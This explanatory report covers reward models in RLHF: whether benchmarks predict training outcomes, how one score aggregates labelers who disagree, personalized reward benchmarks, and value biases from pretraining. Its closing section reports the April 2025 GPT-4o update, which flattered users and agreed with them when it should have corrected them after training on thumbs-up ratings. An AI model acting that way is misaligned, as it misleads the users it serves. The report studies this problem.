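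A reward model's effect can depend heavily on the policy it trains. InternLM2-1.8B, a small reward model, produced the largest gain of all 13 for the OLMo policy. But after the smaller Llama policy was trained with it, a GPT-4 judge preferred that policy's answers to the starting model's less than 1% of the time. The reward model's accuracy on UltraFeedback was 82.8% in both cases.

### Two different results for RewardBench 2

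Much of the apparent conflict between the two papers comes from comparing best-of-n sampling with reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 for best-of-n sampling, which Shang and colleagues did not test. Shang and colleagues found mostly negative correlations in reinforcement learning, where Malik and colleagues also found that the benchmark could not pick out the best reward model.

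Mismatches between reward models and policies are a likely cause of the remaining difference between a weak positive relationship and a negative one. Shang's team used reward models built on Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and InternLM to train policies from three families, so most pairs were mismatched. Malik's results suggest that benchmark scores are a poor guide for such pairs. The training prompts also differed from those in RewardBench 2, which would explain why accuracy on UltraFeedback was the better predictor for all four policies.

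The range of reward models probably mattered too. Of the 11 in Shang's study with published RewardBench 2 scores, nine scored 59.6 or higher. Malik's results had leveled off by that score, so small differences in other qualities, such as reward variance, could easily have determined how the models ranked.

The two teams also measured success differently. Malik's team used standard tests, most of which have right answers, and reported the best version of each policy across several training settings. Choosing the best version hides some of the damage from overoptimization and gives policies that improve slowly more chances to catch up. Shang's team used the same settings for every reward model and scored the results with ArmoRM. ArmoRM is a weak substitute for people, since it was 60.6% accurate on Frick's human comparisons, barely better than always choosing the longer answer. However, Shang's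 team found similar patterns when a GPT model judged the answers.

Shang's team also left out the benchmark's Ties questions, which have several right answers, and replaced its labels with ArmoRM's preferences. The new labels are unlikely to explain the negative correlations, since using ArmoRM for both the labels and the outcome should have made the two agree more. The pattern is similar with the official scores for the larger Llama policy. The reward model with the highest score, 84.1, produced the second-smallest gain, while the one with the lowest, 30.6, produced the second-largest.

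A direct test would use the same set of reward models both to train matched and mismatched policies and for best-of-n sampling, then have people judge all the answers. Neither team ran such a test. For now, RewardBench 2 is a reasonable way to choose a reward model for best-of-n sampling on tasks with right answers, and to rule out very weak ones for reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues advise developers to take the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model, rather than the model itself, and apply it to a model related to their own policy.

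## Labelers who disagree: what one score does to a divided population

The Bradley-Terry model treats disagreement as noise around a shared scale. When people want different things, training still produces one score per answer. Fitting the scores then amounts to a vote, and the result can differ from what would benefit people most.

### A majority with little at stake

Suppose that answer A is better than answer B by 2 units for 60% of people, and that B is better by 6 units for the other 40%. Each person chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, using their own scores. People in the first group then pick A 88.1% of the time, and people in the second group pick it 0.2% of the time. The pooled share for A is:

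0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.002 = 0.529

A reward model trained on these choices learns that A wins 52.9% to 47.1%, so it scores A higher by ln(0.529/0.471) = 0.12. But the average benefit of A over B is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 6 = −1.2, so people are better off with B on average. The group that loses out also loses less under B (2 units for the first group) than under A (6 units for the second).

The minority's strong preference has so little effect because the logistic function levels off. People in the second group, for whom B is better by 6 units, already pick it 99.8% of the time. If B were better for them by 60 units, A's share would fall only from 52.9% to 52.8%, while B's average advantage would rise from 1.2 to 22.8. *The Sign Estimator*, which proposes another way to fit the scores, also finds that the standard method gives strong preferences too little influence and weak ones too much.

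This calculation assumes that a unit of benefit means the same thing in both groups. Choices alone can't establish that, because a person who chooses very consistently looks just like a person with a lot at stake.

Without knowing the labelers' groups, a model can reach at most 52.9% accuracy on this pair, by always predicting A. The comparisons would look the same if all labelers were identical and preferred A by just 0.12, and so would the agreement rate that sets the ceiling on accuracy. A developer would probably conclude that the two answers were about equally good. A model that knew each labeler's group could reach 92.7%.

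The result also depends on who the labelers are. If the first group made up 56% of them instead of 60%, B would get the higher score. A team of 40 contractors could easily differ from the public by that much.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a more realistic example. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from customers, most of whom have high incomes. High-income customers would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. Most users gain slightly, but some students never learn how they could afford college.

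### Why the scores follow the Borda count

With only two answers, the reward model gives the higher score to the one the majority prefers. With more than two, Siththaranjan's team proved that it ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure taken from a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a person prefers it to another answer, averaged over the other answers. In an election where voters rank the candidates, this is equivalent to giving a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower.

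The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn evenly from all the answers, and a model that can give each answer any score. The key step is to ask how the loss changes when the score of one answer, a, changes. The slope is the sum, over all other answers c, of the predicted chance that a beats c minus the actual chance. At the best fit the slope is zero, so:

average predicted chance that a wins = average actual chance that a wins

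The right-hand side is the Borda count. The left-hand side is the average of the logistic function of s(a) − s(c), which rises with s(a). If we count each answer as tying with itself, this average is the same function of the score for every answer. An answer with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score. (Siththaranjan's version also covers training with a small penalty on large scores.)

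The mathematics is older than RLHF. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation to Zermelo's work on chess and the closest earlier version of the theorem to a 2009 paper on voting. Siththaranjan's team applied the mathematics to what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as a labeler's identity or the instructions they followed.

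To see how the Borda count differs from majority rule, add an answer C that everyone considers 2 units worse than B:

| Answer | Share preferring it to A | To B | To C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 52.9% | 59.6% | 56.3% |
| B | 47.1% | – | 88.1% | 67.6% |
| C | 40.4% | 11.9% | – | 26.1% |

A beats both of its rivals, but B has the higher average because it beats C so easily. Nobody's opinion of A or B has changed, but the fitted model now scores B 0.33 above A and predicts that 42% of people will choose A over B, when 52.9% do. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure of the rule, which can pass over an option that beats every other option head-to-head.

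Here the Borda count happens to favor the answer with the higher average benefit. But Siththaranjan's team points out that it gives labelers a reason to lie. If the first group reversed its choices between B and C, B's average would fall to 44.7% and A would come first.

The order also depends on which answers developers choose to compare. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) describes a case with two equal groups and three answers, in which raising the third answer's share of the samples from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. The problem remains even with unlimited comparisons.

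Another of their examples shows how the rule favors compromise. One third of people strongly want long summaries, one third strongly want short ones, and one third slightly prefer medium length. Long and short summaries each have an average benefit of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium ones, but medium summaries win because they narrowly beat each of the others. Shirali's team found a similar result in a Pew survey of 5,101 people about buying electric vehicles. The option that the Borda count ranked first was only the second or third preference of each political group, and a modest change in how often the options were compared produced a different winner.

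Real training departs from the theorem in two ways. First, some developers take a majority vote on each pair before training, which turns a 52.9% majority into a unanimous one. According to Halpern's survey, the scores then rank answers by a different rule, the number of head-to-head votes each one wins. Second, a real reward model can't set each score separately, because the same parameters produce all of them. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a reward model that scores answers by a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one answer below another even when every labeler prefers the first. Their proof uses a specially constructed case, so it doesn't show how common this is.

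### How much average benefit can be lost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how badly a method can do in the worst case. They measure this by the method's distortion, which is the highest average benefit any policy could achieve divided by the average benefit of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 2 means that people get, on average, half the benefit that was possible.

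In their model, each person's benefit from an answer is between 0 and 1, and the person chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula after multiplying the difference in benefit by a constant γ. The larger γ is, the more decisively people choose. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

(γ/2) × (1 + e^(−γ)) / (1 − e^(−γ))

For γ = 5, this is 2.53, and a person with the strongest possible preference picks the favored answer 99.3% of the time.

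An example shows why no method can do better. Suppose about 20% of people get a benefit of 1 from one special answer and nothing from the others. The remaining 80% get nothing from the special answer and 0.1 from each of the others. With γ = 5, labelers split 50–50 on every pair of answers. The special answer has an average benefit of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others, but the comparisons don't distinguish it. If there are many answers, a method can only find the special one by luck.

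The Borda count, and therefore ordinary RLHF with no limit on how far the policy moves, has a worse guarantee. When γ is large, its distortion can reach roughly γ, which is twice the minimum. Gölz et al. proved only that it never exceeds the square of the formula above, which is 6.4 for γ = 5.

The guarantee is much worse when the policy has to stay close to its starting model. Suppose most comparisons involve one answer that the policy almost never writes. The scores of the other answers then depend mainly on how often they beat that one, and are a poor guide to which of them people would prefer. In the worst case, the distortion grows exponentially with γ. This worst case relies on a large mismatch between the answers in the preference data and those the policy writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the two match, which is another reason to collect comparisons of the policy's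 own answers.

These are worst cases, so they don't show how much benefit typical RLHF loses. In the two-answer example, B has the higher average benefit, but the size of the loss as a ratio depends on how much each group gets from its less preferred answer.

### What single comparisons cannot reveal

A developer who has only one anonymous choice per person cannot find the groups in the data and then decide how to weigh them. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that a 50–50 split is equally consistent with three situations: people who all choose at random, two lasting camps of equal size, and people who have no preference but had to pick something. A developer should respond differently to each, for example by averaging out the noise in the first case, personalizing the answers in the second and asking a clarifying question in the third.

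Asking the same person twice separates random choice from lasting disagreement. In the two-group case, two different people agree 50.2% of the time, while one person asked twice gives the same answer 87.2% of the time. In a population of identical people with the same pooled results, both figures would be 50.2%. Saravanan's team shows that the difference between these two rates directly measures lasting disagreement. Letting people abstain reveals how many have no preference. Distinguishing random choice, lasting disagreement and lack of preference requires both repeated questions and the option to abstain. The method assumes that a person's second choice is independent of the first, so it would overstate lasting disagreement if labelers remembered what they chose. The team tested it only on artificial data.

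Asking people to compare more than two answers at once can also reveal how their tastes differ. Suppose there are two nearly identical short answers and one long one, and every pair splits 50–50. If half of people want short answers and half want long ones, the long answer will win about half the time when people choose among all three. If people's tastes for the three answers are unrelated, it will win a third of the time. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that pairwise choices cannot distinguish such cases when scores vary between people according to a normal distribution, but that choices of the best of three can. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) also argues for three-way comparisons. The InstructGPT labelers' rankings provide this kind of information,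 but training on the separate pairs discards it.

Developers may not need to identify every group. Shirali et al. show that two choices from each labeler are enough for an approximate correction toward average benefit. The two choices show how much preferences vary between people, which largely determines how far the pooled result is from the average.

### A majority that goes in circles

Some disagreements have no order for a score to find. Suppose three equal groups rank three answers like this:

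| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose each person ranks A, B, and C consistently, but two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The majority's preferences then form a cycle.

Each answer beats one rival 67% of the time and loses to the other 67% of the time, so all three have a Borda count of 50%. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives them equal scores, so it predicts 50% for every pair, when the true share is 67%. Its average loss is 0.693, the same as guessing, compared with 0.637 for a model that predicts the true shares. Breaking the tie doesn't help much. The best strict orders, such as A above B above C, agree with labelers 67% of the time on two of the pairs and 33% of the time on the third, which averages to 56% accuracy. The reverse orders, such as C above B above A, reach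 44%.

In the cycle, the fitted score can't even reproduce people's choices, whereas in the two-group case it predicts their choices between A and B perfectly and misses only the strength of their preferences.

### Giving each answer a range of scores

Siththaranjan's team proposed distributional preference learning, in which the model predicts a distribution of scores for each answer. In one version, the model outputs a mean and a variance, and the probability that answer A beats answer B is the probability that a random draw from A's distribution exceeds one from B's. In another, it assigns probabilities to a fixed set of possible scores.

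They tested both on Anthropic's data, in which some labelers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The models were not given information about which instruction applied to which comparison. They then measured how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot.

| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
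|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Same, cautious scoring | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed set of scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Same, cautious scoring | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The average of the predicted range was a worse guide than an ordinary score. The improvement came from cautious scoring, which judges each answer by the bottom 1% of its range and so penalizes answers that one set of labelers would strongly dislike. That makes sense for safety, but where labelers differ in taste, it would probably favor bland answers.

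The ranges showed that the data were mixed. In the mean-and-variance model, differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

A range of scores still doesn't show who disagrees with whom. The model draws the scores of A and B independently, so it can't represent that the people who love B are the ones who dislike A. The mean-and-variance version can't represent a cycle either, because it always predicts that the answer with the higher mean will win at least half the time.

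### Giving each answer several scores

When developers know why labelers disagree, they can train a separate reward model for each reason. In Siththaranjan's experiment, the model trained only on harmlessness preferred the harmful answer 3.7% of the time but was useless for judging helpfulness, while the model trained only on helpfulness had the opposite problem. A developer could use both, for example by rejecting any answer with a low harmlessness score and picking the most helpful of the rest. The developer would then choose the tradeoff between the two goals explicitly, instead of letting it depend on how many comparisons each goal had.

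The same approach works for groups of people. If each group in the two-group case had its own score, a developer could see that a slight majority prefers A but that B has the higher average benefit, and decide which matters more. But this requires knowing which group each labeler belongs to.

Halpern and three coauthors proposed a method in 2025 that doesn't need group labels. It trains a small set of reward models whose combined votes match the observed share of people preferring each answer. For the cycle, three reward models with equal weight, one for each ranking, would reproduce the 67% majorities exactly. But many different sets can match the same shares, so the models don't have to correspond to real groups. In the two-group case, the reward models that score A higher would need 52.9% of the total weight, although the first group makes up 60% of the population.

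Other methods use scores that everyone shares but weight them differently for each person, estimating a few weights from a handful of that person's choices. These methods need a record of who made each choice. Benchmarks can test whether they work by varying the person whose preferences the model has to match.

### Comparing answers without a score

A general preference model takes two answers together and predicts which one people will prefer. It doesn't have to place them on a scale, so it can represent a cycle. One such model gives each answer a position on a circle. If A, B and C are 120 degrees apart and the log-odds of one beating another are 0.8 times the sine of the angle between them, the model predicts 67% for each pair, as required.

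The model still has to produce a policy. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy whose answers people prefer at least half the time, on average, over those of any other policy. For the cycle, that policy gives each of the three answers a third of the time. Any policy that always gave the same answer would lose to another policy two-thirds of the time.

Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion any method can guarantee, 2.53 for γ = 5, even when the policy has to stay near its starting model. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines whether the guarantee can hold for several overlapping groups at once, since a good average can hide poor results for one group.

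The guarantee concerns the worst case, so Nash learning can still do worse than an ordinary reward model in a particular case. In the example with answers A, B and C, it always picks A, because A beats both others. The Bradley-Terry model picks B, which has the higher average benefit. With only A and B, both methods pick A. Nash learning solves the problem of cycles, but it uses no more information about how strongly people feel than other methods do.

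Comparing answers directly also takes more computation. To choose among 64 answers, a reward model calculates 64 scores, while comparing every pair takes 2,016 judgments.

### Using the time people take

How long people take to choose may reveal how strongly they feel. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use a standard model from psychology in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. The greater the difference in benefit between the options, the faster the evidence builds and the sooner the person decides. If we ignore the timing, the model gives the same choice probabilities as Bradley-Terry.

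In the two-group case, this model predicts that choices of A will take nearly twice as long on average as choices of B, because most people who choose A have only a mild preference. If everyone were identical, both choices would take equally long on average. Echenique's team estimates the average preference by giving each choice a weight that depends on its timing and averaging the results. They prove that this estimate approaches the true average as the data grow, even if every labeler is anonymous and makes only one choice.

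In their experiments on artificial data and a dataset of decisions about receiving money sooner or later, the method did as well as one that knew the threshold in advance, while a method using only choices stopped improving before reaching the right answer. Comparing two long AI answers differs from these tasks because much of the time goes into reading. The main result also assumes that everyone has the same threshold, so a careful labeler could be mistaken for one with weak preferences. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems, but nobody can yet test the method on standard preference datasets because they don't record response times.

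### Where a single score is good enough

Best-of-n sampling depends only on the order of the scores, which a single score often gets right even when people disagree. Siththaranjan's team proved that the Borda order matches the order of average benefit if people's deviations from the average follow the same distribution for every answer, are independent between answers and meet a mild technical condition. Ordinary carelessness and small differences of taste may come close to meeting these assumptions. The deviations don't follow the same distribution when one answer, such as the information about Pell Grants, divides people much more than the others do.

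Developers could also reasonably pursue goals other than average benefit. The Borda count depends on how each person ranks the answers, so no one gains influence by feeling more strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this can be an advantage, because serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Halpern's survey describes the Borda count as favoring broadly acceptable answers, which many developers would want from a general-purpose assistant.

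But even a defensible ranking can lead to a one-sided policy. If the starting policy writes A and B equally often, best-of-16 sampling will choose A practically every time, although only 52.9% of people prefer it. Reinforcement learning from the same start shifts the policy less if the KL penalty is strong. With β at 0.1, the score difference of 0.12 raises A's share to 76%. With β at 0.02, the share is 99.7%, and the second group almost always gets the answer that is 6 units worse for it.

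Another defense is that one system for everyone has to combine people's preferences somehow. This is true when the system can't tell users apart, and Shirali's team adds that a single policy may be preferable where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. But neither point is a reason to use the Borda count, or to let the result depend on which answers the developers happened to compare.

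The argument is weaker when users reveal what they need. If a student mentions a low family income, the reward model can use that information because it is part of the prompt. If labelers also judge the answers with that student in mind, the score for that prompt no longer has to average over students who don't need the grant.

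## Benchmarks that vary the person: how reward models handle differing preferences

A reward model can adapt its scores to a person when the prompt shows who is asking. RewardBench and similar benchmarks don't test this because they mark the same answer as better for everyone. Two benchmarks from 2026 make the right answer depend on what a particular person wants.

### RMGAP: four answers, each right for someone

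Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, built 1,097 test items in four steps:

1. They took a question from an existing test set, such as a request to define armed robbery.
2. Language models wrote four answers with the same content in different styles. The styles varied in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure.
3. For each answer, a language model that could see all four wrote a prompt describing a situation in which that answer would fit best. It had instructions not to name the style.
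4. Language models paraphrased each prompt twice.

Each item therefore has four answers and 12 prompts. These are the four situations for armed robbery:

| What the person wants | The matching answer |
|---|---|
| A precise definition for legal documents in a criminal case | Two formal sentences |
| An explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop | A long, chatty explanation that imagines a bank robbery |
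| Just the basics, without legal jargon | A short, informal paragraph |
| A detailed legal analysis covering different jurisdictions | A long, formal paragraph |

The reward model scores all four answers under each prompt and succeeds if the matching answer scores highest. Guessing succeeds 25% of the time. A model that ranks the answers in the same order under every prompt, for example by how well they are written, also succeeds 25% of the time, because its top answer is right for only one of the four situations.

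The paraphrases measure consistency, which is how often all three wordings of a prompt produce the same order of answers. The table compares three of the 24 scoring systems that Zhou and Li tested with two simple strategies:

| Scoring system | Right answer first of four | Right answer in a pair | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four answers | 49.27% | 69.77% | 16.34% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 49.16% | 69.97% | 57.95% |
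| Qwen3-235B, rating each answer out of ten | 34.61% | 58.08% | 40.01% |
| Guessing | 25% | 50% | 0.17% |
| Same order for every prompt | 25% | 50% | 100% |

A large general-purpose language model scored highest, at 49.27%. Skywork's scalar reward model, with 8 billion parameters, scored almost the same. A model would score about 49% if it always picked the right answer for about a third of the prompts and guessed at random on the rest.

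The test is hard because the four answers have much the same content, so a model can't rule any out as wrong and has to infer from the situation which style would suit the person. The right answer must also beat all of the other three. If Skywork's 70% success rate in pairs applied independently to each comparison, the right answer would come first only 34% of the time, so 49% is better than expected from its pairwise rate.

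Flaws in the benchmark may account for some of the missing 51%. Language models wrote the prompts and answers and did most of the checking. People inspected a random 20% of the items, but Zhou and Li do not report how often people pick the intended answer. Someone preparing legal documents could reasonably prefer the long formal answer about armed robbery to the two-sentence one. The highest achievable score is therefore unknown, and probably below 100%.

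Qwen3-235B's low consistency when ranking may partly reflect sensitivity to the order of the answers, because the team shuffled them before each ranking. High consistency isn't necessarily good, since a model that ignores the prompt is perfectly consistent. When models rate the answers out of ten instead of ranking them, a tie for first place counts as a failure. With this method, three smaller language models did worse than guessing.

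Skywork's model scored highest on chat questions, at 56%, and lowest on math and code, at 42%. It scored 53% on safety, but the safety items use only harmless questions that look dangerous, and the team removed refusals, so this score does not show whether the model would reward a harmful answer that a user asked for. The tests also left out the leading companies' proprietary models, which might do better.

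### Personalized RewardBench: preferences from a person's history

In RMGAP, the prompt describes the situation. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead supplies a profile of the person, consisting of the ten past posts most relevant to the question. The benchmark has 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle or society, each from a different person. Each question comes with a list of about five things the person wanted an answer to cover.

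Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, wrote two answers to each question. It was instructed to cover the items on the list in the better answer and avoid them in the worse one.

Five annotators then rated every answer from 1 to 5. For covering what the person wanted, the better answers averaged 4.8 to 4.9 and the worse answers 1.4 to 1.5. The worse answers also scored 0.3 to 0.7 lower on accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, so the ratings don't quite support Ma and colleagues' conclusion that the answers differ only in covering what the person wanted. Because the annotators were not the people who had asked the questions, their ratings confirm that the answers follow the list but don't show that the original person would have chosen the same answer.

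Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy, 75.94% on lifestyle questions. The best scalar reward model, InternLM2-7B, reached 74.95% on questions about society. But the models had no access to the profiles in these tests, so they couldn't adapt to each person. These figures therefore mostly measure how often what a person wants matches generally good advice.

An example from the paper illustrates the overlap. A doctoral student who is bored with their research asks whether to tell their supervisor. The better answer recommends talking honestly with the supervisor and proposing a new direction, while the worse one suggests changing the research without addressing whether to tell the supervisor. Most people would notice that omission without knowing anything about the student.

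Writing style also partly predicts which answer is better. Simple classifiers that used only features such as sentence length or common function words identified the better answer 61–65% of the time. Several of the reward models scored in the same range, which weakens Ma and colleagues' claim that the classifier results are evidence against a stylistic shortcut. Paraphrasing the answers barely changed the reward models' accuracy, which is stronger evidence against one.

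Adding the profiles lowered the accuracy of general reward models. These models had not been trained on such input, and old posts are only indirect evidence of what someone wants now. Results improved when another language model first turned the posts into a list of likely wishes. Given a list of the person's actual wishes, Gemini 3 Flash reached 98–99% accuracy. A capable model can easily apply an explicit list, so the difficult part is working out what the person wants.

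The team also tested whether benchmark accuracy predicts results in use. They used six reward models for best-of-16 sampling and for reinforcement learning with a very small policy. A language model then judged how well the answers covered each person's list. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and these judgments was 0.26 for best-of-16 sampling and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. Two older benchmarks of personal preferences had lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14.

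Six models are too few to support Ma and colleagues' claim that their benchmark is a faithful predictor. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. InternLM2-1.8B had the lowest accuracy of the six but produced the second-best results in both uses. Without it, the correlations would be 0.7 and 0.9.

### Following a request is different from knowing a population

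These benchmarks mainly test whether a reward model can match an answer to a stated or implied request. Predicting what a group of people would choose when nobody has described the answer they want is a different ability. For example, a reward model could do well on RMGAP and still fail to predict whether Brazilians and Italians prefer different advice about grief.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested this second ability in seven reward models, most of them from 2023. Elle gave the models multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys, converted the models' scores for the options into percentages, and compared these with the answers of 60 groups. Elle then added a description of a person to the prompt, such as a statement that the person was born female. If a model had learned how that group's opinions differed, its percentages should have moved toward the group's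 answers.

The descriptions had very little effect, and most models matched a group's opinions better without them. RMGAP's prompts probably work better because they describe a task that calls for a certain kind of answer. A person's sex or income indicates an answer only if the model has learned how opinions vary with it. Newer reward models might have learned more about this than the ones Elle tested.

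Without any description, the models tended to match the same groups best. Their rankings of the groups had an average correlation of 0.67, and they came closest to people from the American South with less formal education. The method could explain part of this pattern. If a reward model gives all the options similar scores, its percentages will be nearly equal, and they will best match whichever group is most evenly divided.

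### Who chose what

Two public datasets record who made each choice. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) introduced PRISM, which covers 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Each participant filled in a survey, then held about six conversations with language models, often on controversial subjects. In the first turn of each conversation, they rated answers from up to four models on a sliding scale.

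Participants in the survey rated the importance of several qualities from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged 86 to 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. Alignment with values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26, so participants disagreed more about its importance. A single score can probably serve people fairly well where they all want accuracy, but less well where they disagree about whose values an answer should reflect.

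PRISM is limited as a test of disagreement because each prompt came from one person and only that person rated the answers. If two people prefer different kinds of answer, the difference could come from their questions. All participants also took part in English.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) addressed both problems with a survey of 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants read everything in a local language. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among four answers, three of which the team had selected by hand to express different values.

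The team scored people's choices on two scales from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. In all five countries, the scores clustered around the middle, but a substantial share of people fell into each of the four combinations of values. A separate reward model for each country would therefore still combine opposed preferences.

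The answers of 21 language models varied much less than people's. In English, nearly all of them leaned toward secular values and self-expression, while only 41% of people's scores did. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models moved the other way in Hindi.

This lack of variety limits what preference data can record. If someone who has lost a relative wants an answer that mentions their faith, but all four answers on offer are secular, their choice can't show that preference. When a language model wrote four answers independently, on average only 15% of the sets contained an answer expressing traditional values, and only 30% contained one emphasizing security. Asking the model to write all four together and make them represent diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

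Zhang and colleagues then tested how much this matters for training. For each of PRISM's prompts, they had GPT-4o choose the answer closest to a given value, such as tradition, and they trained policies on those choices. The policies barely moved toward the value when GPT-4o chose among PRISM's original answers, even though these came from 21 language models. When it chose among deliberately varied answers, the trained policies beat the original models about 70–90% of the time. GPT-4o also judged the results, so the experiment shows the effect of varied answers rather than how well a policy would satisfy real people.

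The team used this method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the same answers for 2,582 of the prompts, so researchers can measure disagreement directly. The median participant made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM, which gives methods that learn individual preferences more data per person.

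### When several answers are equally good

The 102 Ties questions in RewardBench 2 test whether a reward model treats equally good answers alike. For example, a request to name a color of the rainbow has seven right answers and many wrong ones.

Malik and colleagues check whether every right answer scores above every wrong one, and whether the gap between the lowest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one is larger than the spread among the right answers. If the right answers score between 2.0 and 3.0 and the best wrong answer scores 1.5, the reward model passes the first check but fails the second, because the gap is 0.5 and the spread is 1.0.

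Reinforcement learning magnifies score differences when the KL penalty is weak, so a policy might rarely name green just because red scored slightly higher.

The Ties questions cover facts, so they don't test how reward models score answers that are equally defensible but appeal to different people. On questions of value, a reward model's preferences may come from its training data, the language model it started as, or both.

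### Auditing the values that reward models favor

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten leading reward models score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word, part of a word or symbol that a language model handles as one unit, and each model had between about 128,000 and 256,000 tokens.

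Of two reward models from the same developer, the one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "love", and the one built on Meta's Llama scored "freedom" highest. The Gemma-based model's lowest-scoring answers were mostly slurs and words for violence, while many of the Llama-based model's were fragments of computer code.

The team also compared the reward models' rankings with one from a website where 12,515 people had voted on which of two things they ranked higher. For an average reward model, the correlation with the human ranking (Kendall's tau) was 0.29, so the two put about 65% of pairs in the same order. The reward models agreed with one another on about 78% of pairs. People ranked the universe first, while the reward models ranked it 320th on average. However, the website's users are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures.

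A more worrying difference involved terms for groups of people. "Black people" ranked about 200th among more than 7,000 items on the website but 6,591st on average among the reward models. Christian and colleagues suspect that such terms appear mainly in rejected answers in the training data, so the models learn to mark down the terms themselves. One-word answers are an extreme test, because a term can be inappropriate in one context and ordinary in another. Most answers in preference data are also longer, so labelers' choices do little to determine the scores of single words.

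A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), examined the effect of the starting model. It used 54 versions of the question and lists of words that psychologists associate with two kinds of value. Reward models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively high, while those built on Gemma favored words about relationships, such as "friends". The original language models showed the same difference before any reward training.

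The team trained reward models from both starting points on the same 77,000 comparisons, with the same settings, to rule out differences in the training data as the cause. The difference between the models narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Two reward models trained on the same human choices can therefore still favor different values.

In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, the difference between the Llama and Gemma reward models shrank with more data, but it took about 100,000 comparisons to largely remove it, more than twice the size of HelpSteer3-Preference. Even then, reward models built on a third language model, Qwen, differed from both. An existing pair of reward models differed markedly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons, although their developers had used a method designed to preserve some of the original language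 model's abilities.

The follow-up measured scores for single words and did not train policies, so it does not show how much of the difference would appear in a finished assistant's answers. Its results still give developers a reason to test reward models built on more than one language model, especially for questions with few comparisons in their preference data.

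## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: length, confidence and flattery

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the language models in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic: it agreed with users or flattered them when it should have corrected them. Training for the update had included a reward signal based on users' ratings, and the users who tried the model before launch seemed to like it. OpenAI started withdrawing the update on April 28.

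### What OpenAI established and what it inferred

OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT-4o update on Friday, April 25, 2025. By Sunday it saw that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours. OpenAI published a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29 and a more detailed one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on May 2.

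OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

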